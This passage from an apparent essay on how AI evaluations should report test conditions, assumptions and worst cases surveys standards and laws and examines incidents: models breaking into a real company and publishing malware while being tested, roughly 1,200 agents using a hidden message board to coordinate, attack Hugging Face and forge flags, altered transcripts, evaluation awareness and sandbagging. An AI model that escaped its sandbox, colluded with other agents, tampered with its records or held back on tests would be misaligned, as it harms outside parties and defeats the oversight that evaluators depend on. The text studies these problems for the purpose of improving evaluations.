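The draft goes less far on worst cases. It mentions, as an emerging practice, that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, but it does so in the part on setting objectives. The researchers at Princeton University wanted NIST to cover this in reporting too, so that evaluators would give the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the average. An accuracy score counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database as one failure each. The researchers based their case on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which reliability improved much less than accuracy. They call the findings preliminary, and they were recommending their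 own measures of reliability, but the point about averages doesn't depend on the findings or those measures.

CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports, and ISED, Canada's innovation department, refers evaluators to it. ISED expects templates to spread but wants them to stay flexible, because rigid ones can encourage gaming. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one of the six groups in NIST's AI consortium will write standard templates for documenting AI models and their testing.

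Under ISED's minimum list, an evaluator should state the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflict of interest. STREAM requires reports to disclose some affiliations but has no general criterion for conflicts of interest. A reader would want to know if the company selling a model also paid for its test.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about settings. Under the guidance, evaluators should document whether safeguards were on and why, any attempts to bypass them, and which company served the model. They should report the level of reasoning effort alongside the result. If the model outputs text saying it thinks it is being tested, they should report that and discuss how it might affect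 validity.

Most of these duties concern the evaluator's records. The Network wants evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, so that someone can interpret the logs later. It also wants them to record the settings they tried and abandoned. An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still publish only a two-line summary, though the records could be checked if a dispute arose.

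The guidance also tells evaluators to tune prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. This split is worth reporting because prompts tuned on the test questions may suit only those questions. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning. In the hacking example, that would leave 40 to 60 of the 200 tasks for the final score. With 50 tasks, the margin of error would be about twice as wide as with 200.

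For risk assessment, the Network recommends worst-case statistics over averages but doesn't specify which ones. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but tests of agents, safeguards and propensity are outside its scope. These make up a large share of the tests in which a worst case matters most.

Researchers have also proposed common formats, including EvalCards, Eval Factsheets and Evaluation Cards, so that readers can compare results that now appear in incompatible forms on leaderboards, in model cards and on company blogs. Eval Factsheets is a questionnaire about who made an evaluation, what it covers, what it consists of, how it works and how reliable it is. It mainly describes the evaluation itself, which stays the same from one model to the next, so a thorough factsheet for the 200 hacking tasks could still omit the token limit in the run that produced 41%.

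### How older fields handle conditions and assumptions

In another draft, NIST AI 300-1, NIST explains that "shall" in a voluntary standard creates no legal duty, but that anyone who claims to conform to the standard must meet the requirement. Older standards work the same way, and an outside body often checks the claim.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water. A laboratory's report must identify the item and the method, give the dates of the test, and state any departure from the method. It must also describe specific test conditions, such as temperature or humidity, if readers need them to interpret the result. The laboratory judges what readers need. This works reasonably well in a field where people have known for decades which conditions matter. It would work less well for AI agents, since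 few people would have guessed that the test machine's memory could change a score by 6 points.

Another of its rules, which would transfer easily to AI evaluation, requires the laboratory to label any information supplied by a customer as the customer's, and to add a disclaimer if that information could affect the validity of the result. Suppose the developer in the hacking example tells an outside evaluator that it is serving the model at full quality. The evaluator usually can't check this, so under the laboratory rule the report would read "according to the developer, the model ran at full quality".

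Under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, each evaluation starts from a document called a security target. It lists the threats the product should resist, the policies it should enforce, and the assumptions about its operating environment. A firewall's security target might assume that its administrators are trustworthy and that it stands in a locked room. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them, so the certificate offers little assurance to a buyer who puts the firewall in an unlocked corridor.

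Common Criteria allows assumptions about the product's surroundings, but not about the product's behaviour. In the hacking test, an evaluator could assume that nobody outside the team can alter the test machine, but not that the model behaves as it would outside a test, because that assumption is about the model being evaluated. An AI evaluator may have no choice but to make the second assumption, even though the results depend heavily on it.

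Common Criteria also limits how strong an attacker the evaluation considers. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and they test the product against attackers up to a chosen level. The resulting claim of resistance covers only attackers up to that level. The worst case therefore has a stated limit, which makes this approach the closest model among the older standards for tests of AI safeguards.

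Computer benchmarks have the strictest rules on settings. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which runs benchmarks for database systems, requires a full disclosure report with each result. For its main benchmarks, the report must list every setting the tester changed from its default, and a TPC-certified auditor checks the result before publication. Vendors comply because they can't advertise an official TPC score otherwise.

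SPEC, which runs processor benchmarks, separates results by how much tuning they involve. A "base" score requires the tester to compile all programs written in the same language with the same settings, while a "peak" score allows different settings for each program. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, has a closed division, in which everyone runs an equivalent model, and an open division that allows more freedom. Such labels would have prevented much of the confusion over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, where 62.7% resembles a base score and 99.9% resembles a peak score.

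These rules exist to stop vendors from inflating their scores. In a test for dangerous capability, however, a developer may prefer a low score, and too little effort is harder to detect than too much tuning. A complete list of settings shows what the evaluator did but not whether a competent attacker would have done better, which is why STREAM puts so much weight on elicitation.

### What the law requires

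The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal requirement to disclose test conditions. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it commit to giving the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing such a model in the EU.

The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's large-scale risks. It must also describe the tasks and how the evaluators ran the tests, scored the tasks and elicited the model's capabilities. It must compare scores across model versions and evaluation settings, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are chosen randomly because a developer who picked them could leave out unfavorable ones.

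The Code requires the developer to report some assumptions and part of the worst case. The developer must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited. When it justifies going ahead, it must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An appendix sets standards for the tests. The Network notes that they must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

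The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and keep documentation of their evaluation methods and results, whether or not they have signed the Code. Signing is one way to show compliance with the Act, and developers that don't sign must show it by other means. Most readers will never see a full Model Report, because it goes to the AI Office and the Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only as far as the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

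California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but requires much less detail about tests. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to state the token limit, the harness or which safeguards were active. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them.

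SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This might cover statements that omit test conditions. Suppose a developer wrote that its model "cannot carry out serious cyberattacks" based on a test with one attempt per task and a low token limit. A prosecutor could argue that leaving out those conditions made the statement misleading. The developer could answer that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time, which the law accepts as a defence. It is hard to predict how a court would decide.

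New York nearly required much more. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. This would have covered nearly every setting that matters, but only in developers' records, not in what they publish. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that largely replaced the bill's approach with one close to California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

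### The gaps

These documents cover the ordinary settings of a test well, but they cover assumptions less well. An evaluator who followed STREAM and the Network's guidance would report the model version, safeguards, harness, budget, number of runs and margin of error. Of the assumptions behind the 41%, STREAM thoroughly covers only correct grading. None of its 28 criteria concerns whether the model had seen the tasks during training, whether the provider served it at full quality, or whether it recognised the test. The Network warns about all three, but it doesn't require a single list of the evaluator's assumptions and any evidence for each.

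Many of the documents mention worst cases, but few define them. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the highest score to be the most informative statistics in most cases. But they don't ask evaluators to define the range of attempts, budgets and safeguards covered by the search for the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of runs.

| Standard or law | Test conditions | Assumptions | Worst case | Binding? |
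|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Detailed, but resource limits only for full credit | Only as limitations of the test | Highest score suggested, with no defined range | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Settings of the test | Caution about factors outside the statistics | Emerging practice | No |
| Network guidance | Detailed, mostly for the evaluator's records | Evaluation awareness, if the model voices it | Recommended for risk assessment, not defined | No |
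| ISO/IEC 17025 | Where needed to interpret the result | Customer's information labelled as such | None | On laboratories that claim conformity |
| Common Criteria | Exact product and configuration | Full list, surroundings only | Attackers up to a stated level | On those seeking certification |
| TPC | Every changed setting | None | None | On those publishing official results |
| EU Code of Practice | How evaluators ran, scored and elicited | About the model's use and integration | Risk with safeguards compared with full elicitation | On signatories, as a voluntary commitment |
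| California SB 53 | None specified, summaries only | None | None | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (amended) | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Yes, from January 2027 |

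## How to state assumptions and check that they held

An evaluator can list the assumptions behind a result in a register, a table with one row per assumption. Each row gives the assumption, the evidence for it, who verified it, which way the result would move if it were false, and what would show that it was false.

An assumption can be checked only if it is worded precisely. "The test environment was isolated" is too vague, because it could mean isolated from the internet, from other test runs, or from the scoring program. "Throughout each run, the test machine could connect only to the model" is better, because anyone with the network logs can check it.

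The evidence and the person who verified it are listed in separate columns, so that readers can see when an assumption is supported only by the developer's statement.

### A register for the 41%

For the invented hacking test, the register might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Who verified it | Score if it is false | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines could connect only to the model | Attempts to reach 20 outside addresses failed before the first run and after the last | Evaluator | Probably too high, since the model could look up solutions | Other traffic in the network logs |
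| No run could read anything that another run had left | Each run had a fresh machine, but all used one store of software packages | Nobody, for the package store | Too high, with too narrow a margin of error | A marker file left by one run and visible in another |
| All 200 tasks can be solved | A known solution works for 188, and the other 12 have none | Evaluator, for the 188 | Too low | An expert's finding that a task's flaw cannot be exploited |
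| The model did not see the tasks or solutions in training | The developer searched its training data and found neither | Developer only | Too high | A much lower score on new tasks of equal difficulty |
| The developer served the release version at full quality | The developer's statement | Developer only | Usually too low | A higher score from the released product on the same tasks |
| The model tried its best | No sign of holding back in its reasoning on the 118 failures | Evaluator | Too low | A large jump in score after brief training on similar tasks |
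| The model treats users' requests as it treated the test | None | Nobody | Too high or too low | A different refusal rate on similar requests from real users |

The developer's threshold for restrictions is 50%, so the assumptions that matter most are those that would make 41% too low if they were false. For some of these, the possible error is limited. If all 12 tasks without a known solution are impossible, the model solved 82 of the remaining 188, or 43.6%, which is still below 50%. The possible error from a model holding back has no such limit, so that row deserves more work even though its evidence looks stronger than the developer's word alone.

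The row on training data is hard for an outsider to verify. Keeping the tasks secret reduces the risk that the model trained on them, but a search of the training data for their exact text could miss a solution that someone had paraphrased in a blog post. Testing the model on 30 new tasks of similar difficulty would give the evaluator independent evidence, though with so few tasks only a large drop in score would be distinguishable from chance.

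If an assumption turns out to be false, the evaluator should count the runs it affected. Suppose a model solved 82 of 200 tasks, or 41%, but the logs show that 30 of the runs were on machines with an open internet connection, and that the model solved 18 of those 30 tasks. Leaving out the 30 runs gives 64 of 170, or 38%, while counting the 18 successes as failures gives 64 of 200, or 32%. The best remedy is to repeat the 30 runs on machines without internet access. If that's impossible, the report should give all three percentages.

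### What METR asked OpenAI to confirm

An outside evaluator usually has to ask the developer about training. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Writing for METR in an online discussion, Sato explained that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and said the redactions had no effect on its conclusions. Readers still could not see exactly what OpenAI had vouched for.

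METR published more in November 2025, in its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that further development along the existing trend was unlikely to bring AI that automated AI research or operated independently of humans. Like the GPT-5 evaluation, this conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's assertions, which METR now summarised beside the assumptions they supported:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer, in summary |
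|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | Its capabilities fit the trend in training computation, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
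| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety, security or evidence at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of its security-critical work |
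| METR's projection of future progress used reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR assumed all of these answers were true without independently verifying any of them. It had indirect evidence for some, such as the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, which was in line with the trend. But it had no comparable way to check what OpenAI had rewarded in training or what its researchers knew. The phrase "no known evidence that would directly contradict" the results also doesn't cover indirect evidence or evidence that nobody looked for.

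On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. Two days later, it sent OpenAI a draft report with results collected after the warning. None of the five assumptions in the table covers whether the test version worked properly, which is a good reason to give that assumption its own row.

METR calculated how the time horizon would change if some of its own judgments were wrong. Counting the model's cheating as success raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Also dropping seven faulty tasks raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. A reader could therefore disagree with METR about cheating and still accept its conclusion. An assumption that hardly matters for one model can decide the result for another, as the treatment of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later.

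For the Sol evaluation, METR received updated answers to its questionnaire and access to the model's raw reasoning, but it did not publish a table of assumptions and answers. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR took OpenAI's detection of this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But METR said it could not tell from a traditional pre-release test whether a later model that misbehaved less had improved or had learned to evade monitoring. To find out, it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

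METR has obtained some of that access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information about how the companies used them. The report states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful because readers can't judge the importance of a redaction themselves. In the Sol evaluation, though, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR cautioned against treating its work as formal oversight.

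### When "no internet access" was false

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody verifies that a test environment is isolated. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

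In one exercise, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems in four runs. It extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

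These incidents harmed outsiders and made the test results harder to interpret. An open connection can raise a score, but here it drew the models away from the task. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and spent most of the session trying to upload its package, including searching for an email provider and a phone number. Such a failed run is poor evidence that the model couldn't have solved the exercise in a sealed environment. Where the intended target was hard to reach, a failure may reflect a fault in the environment.

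Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to these incidents, too few to affect an average score. But to judge the scores, a reader needs to know how many runs had an open connection, including those in which the model did no harm. Anthropic did not give that number in its July disclosure.

The false statement in the prompt also made it harder to judge the models' tendencies. A model that attacks a real company after its evaluator told it everything was simulated may be reckless or merely misinformed. In July, Anthropic leaned towards the second explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

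Anthropic later conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It had shown the outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs about 1% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because a model offers more judgments when asked directly. However, the model had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation, so the gap isn't only due to a lack of comment.

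Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with edited evidence. Adding stronger signs of a real system shortly before the model committed to the upload raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned the real upload route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents.

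Anthropic's first search for incidents also relied on a false assumption. It covered the transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but missed a set in which models also had access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as severe.

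US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest of the first three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth went undetected for about seven months. Throughout that time, network logs and transcripts contained evidence that the assumption was false, but nobody had looked at them closely enough. A register should therefore name who will review such evidence and when.

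Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the checks it now asks of outside evaluators that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Verify the network isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.
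- State in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and stop the run if it goes out of scope.

Anthropic also wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the claim becomes false and may mislead the model, while the instruction still applies. But an instruction alone is a weak barrier. When Anthropic replayed points in the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the permitted scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

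### When 1,200 separate runs were not separate

OpenAI's failure in July involved a different kind of isolation. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which OpenAI meant to be fully isolated from the others. But the agents all installed software from the same package store, which was not designed to stop users from seeing each other's activity.

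Agents found the connection while looking for ways to cheat, usually on tasks that were impossible by mistake. One agent made a message board by creating directories in the store's cache. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

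This undermined several assumptions evaluators rely on when they interpret a score. Agents with the same task formed teams, so a success could reflect the ability of a group. Failing an impossible task was not evidence about an agent's ability. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the software.

The agents didn't simply submit those flags, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the flags would have earned passing scores, and only the agents' mistaken belief protected the benchmark from this form of cheating.

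The agents also researched ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been altered, for example to show one command when another had run. All the alterations it saw were small, but evaluators use transcripts to check many other assumptions, including whether a model cheated or held back, so at least one record, such as the network log, should be out of the model's reach.

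METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

Sharing information between runs can raise a score and also make its margin of error too narrow. In the invented test, the margin around 41% is about 7 points if the 200 results are independent. Suppose the runs formed 20 groups of 10, the runs in each group shared what they found, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 200 runs count as about 54 independent ones and the margin grows to about 13 points.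 The correction doesn't adjust the score for the extra tasks that agents solved by sharing, so the evaluator would have to separate the runs and repeat them.

### Does the model know, and does it hold back?

A model that recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would with users and make a propensity result look too good. It may also deliberately underperform, or sandbag, which makes a capability score too low. Recognition alone doesn't prove that either happened, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual.

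In some tests, models often seem to recognize that they are being tested. In May 2026 Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that Claude suspected an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% of those in a destructive coding test. The figure for real use was under 1%, according to Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026). None of these suspicions appeared in the model's visible reasoning, so checking only what the model wrote would have missed them all. But the tool can produce false explanations, as Anthropic acknowledged in its study of the July incidents, so 26% is a rough estimate.

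A higher count of written remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognised more tests. Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness* attributes this mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also considers it possible that a model would underperform on a dangerous-capability test to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it also intends to keep arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests, such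 as those based on monitoring after release. This is sensible, because a more realistic test may lower the measured rate of recognition without showing how much recognition goes undetected.

METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model it thought could fairly easily recognize a METR test. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. An automated monitor covered 51 of them. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If about 7% of such runs contained this kind of reasoning, a monitor with that detection rate would find none in 51 runs about 5% of the time. This is decent evidence against frequent sandbagging that shows up in the model's written reasoning, but it has little bearing on sandbagging that doesn't. METR itself called its evidence weak.

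### Reporting a rate that is itself uncertain

A report should give the share of transcripts the detector flagged, describe the detector, and estimate the true rate under different error rates. If the detector catches a share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the true rate is (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags 52 of the 200 transcripts in the hacking test, or 26%. The evaluator doesn't know its error rates on hacking tasks, so the report could include a table like this:

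| Real cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Estimated rate of recognition | Highest possible score if the model held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 23% | 54% |
| 80% | 1% | 32% | 60% |
| 50% | 1% | 51% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the model recognised the test as often on the 118 failed tasks as on all 200, and that it could have solved every failed task on which it recognised the test. That is an extreme assumption, and no evidence here supports it. But all three figures exceed the developer's 50% threshold, so the evaluator can't dismiss sandbagging merely because 26% seems low.

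To narrow the range, the evaluator has to measure whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Comparing scores on flagged and unflagged tasks is an easy first step, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. A better test keeps the tasks the same and changes whether the model recognises them as tests. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has experimented with suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness. If the hacking score stayed near 41% after such a change, sandbagging in response to the test would be less likely, provided that the change had removed the recognition without damaging the model's skill.

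An evaluator measuring propensity can compare the test with real use. Before releasing gpt-5.4-thinking, OpenAI piloted a check that estimated how often safety-relevant behaviour occurred on de-identified conversations representative of its users' traffic. These conversations should look less like a test, but they will contain few examples of rare and serious misuse.

In the invented report, the entry could read: "Our detector flagged signs of evaluation awareness in 26% of transcripts. We estimate that the model recognised the test on 23% to 51% of tasks, depending on the detector's error rates, which we have not measured on hacking tasks. We found no written sign of deliberate underperformance, but we did not test whether recognising the test changed the model's score."

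## How to choose the worst case to test

A worst case needs a stated range of conditions, but the hacking test itself gives no basis for limiting that range. The evaluator could always add more attempts, a better harness or another month of training. A sensible way to set the limits is to decide whose worst case the test should represent.

### Starting from who might cause harm

A threat model describes who might cause harm with a model, by what route, and with what skill and resources. The evaluator can derive most of the test settings from a written threat model. An attacker's money limits how many tokens and attempts they can use, and their time limits how long a run can last. Their skill determines how good the harness is and whether a person steers the model. Their access determines whether they face the safeguards and whether they can train the model further.

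For the hacking test, the threat model might look like this:

| Source of harm | Skill and resources | Access | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious customer | No hacking skill, an evening, $20 | Ordinary account | Released model, safeguards on, plain requests |
| Criminal group | Competent hackers, a month, $10,000 | Several ordinary accounts | Released model, safeguards under attack, good harness, many attempts |
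| State agency with stolen weights | Machine-learning experts, a year, $5 million | The weights | No safeguards, further training, very large budget |
| The model itself, on an ordinary job | Its own ability | The tools it has for the job | A task in which hacking would be an unrequested shortcut |

OpenAI plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Planning for malicious users requires testing capability and safeguards, while planning for unauthorised actions requires testing the model's propensity to take them.

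The criminal group's $10,000 would pay for many attempts. In December 2026 the UK's AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price the group could pay for 59 runs, so a test that allowed only one run would fall well short of the group's worst case.

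The risk of getting caught also limits attempts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an OpenAI model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-resourced attacker who searches public code offline might make that many tries. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably wouldn't, because each failure could alert the defenders.

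The worst case also has to include future use, because people get better at using a model after its release. To estimate the improvement, the evaluator can take a model from a year ago and compare its scores with its original harness and with the best harness available today. Suppose the difference is 12 points. If the developer will repeat the hacking test in six months and can still add restrictions then, it should allow about 6 points for improvement and act at 44% instead of its 50% threshold. The allowance is crude, since the next year's improvement could be larger. The developer of an open-weight model can't add restrictions later, because anyone can download the weights, so the allowance has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use the model.

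### Safeguards on, off or under attack

Testing with plain requests and the safeguards on shows what the curious customer would get. Turning the safeguards off shows what the model can do if they fail or someone steals the weights. The criminal group falls between these two cases, and the closest test for it is to have skilled people try to defeat the safeguards.

The result of such a test depends on how hard the testers try. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. That was roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. A criminal group with a month and comparable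 skill would probably succeed too, so the score with safeguards off is the better guide to what the group could do, although monitoring and account bans would still slow it down.

An evaluator can account for repeated attacks in the scoring. In some of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attacks. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers (automatic filters) and other protections it uses in production, so they measure one layer of the safeguards. Because "safeguards on" could mean any combination of layers, STREAM requires a report to state which ones were active.

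### Why a model trained not to refuse may be weaker

An evaluator can test a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse, instead of attacking the safeguards. This saves time and prevents refusals from hiding a capability. But the extra training changes the weights that hold the model's skills. If it rewards any answer that complies, a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one, and the model can become less accurate. Training on a small set of mediocre example answers can also reduce accuracy, because the model learns to imitate them.

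Suppose the released model refused 30 of the 200 hacking tasks and solved 82 of the other 170. A version trained not to refuse solves 80 tasks, 12 of the 30 that the released model refused and 68 of the other 170. An attacker who got the released model to comply without retraining it, and did as well as the retrained version on the 30 refused tasks, would solve 94 tasks, or 47%. The totals of 82 and 80 make it look as if refusals hardly mattered and the worst case is about 41%, because the 12 tasks gained through training are offset by the 14 lost.

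Training a model to stop refusing does not have to reduce its general performance. Wallace and colleagues rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. With mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its performance on general benchmarks, such as a set of difficult science questions. An evaluator should check for a loss by running harmless tasks before and after the training. It is also worth running the dangerous tasks on both versions, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and taking the higher score as the starting point for the worst case.

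### Ordinary or maximum computation

Testing with an ordinary amount of computation is the right way to predict what most customers will see. For a dangerous capability, the limit on computation should match the attacker's budget, even if that is far above normal use. AISI found that raising the usual caps on an agent's computation changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be improving.

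OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra under conditions well beyond ordinary use. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections. The browser build turned out to lack some of the public release's security measures, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the public release. Human experts supervised but could not suggest ideas, so even this test did not represent the worst case for an attacker who steers the model.

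The security company Irregular tested Astra on attacks against current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63% success rate on the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding notes that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, reported a working attack on a hardened operating system. The targets and set-ups differed, so computation may not explain the different outcomes. Still, a reader who saw only Irregular's result could easily have set the upper limit too low.

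More computation doesn't always improve a model's score. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of a model answer biology questions independently and took the most common answer, adding copies did not raise the score. An evaluator can therefore increase the computation in steps and stop when the score levels off or the computation reaches the most the attacker could use. Several steps without improvement are better evidence of a plateau than one, because a score can stay flat for a while and then rise.

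### Further training and open-weight models

An evaluator can usually test a closed model without changing its weights, unless the threat model includes theft or the developer sells fine-tuning. But anyone with the skill and equipment can train an open-weight model further. In 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

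Developers had estimated the harms of recent open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would modify that version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise states that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

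The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It also assumed that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. This upper limit makes sense because an attacker who could build one would have little need for OpenAI's.

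Wallace and colleagues trained the model not to refuse, then tried to maximise its abilities in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they did not train further.

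| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of further training | Large gains on many tests, partly because refusals stopped | Small gain, within the margin of error |
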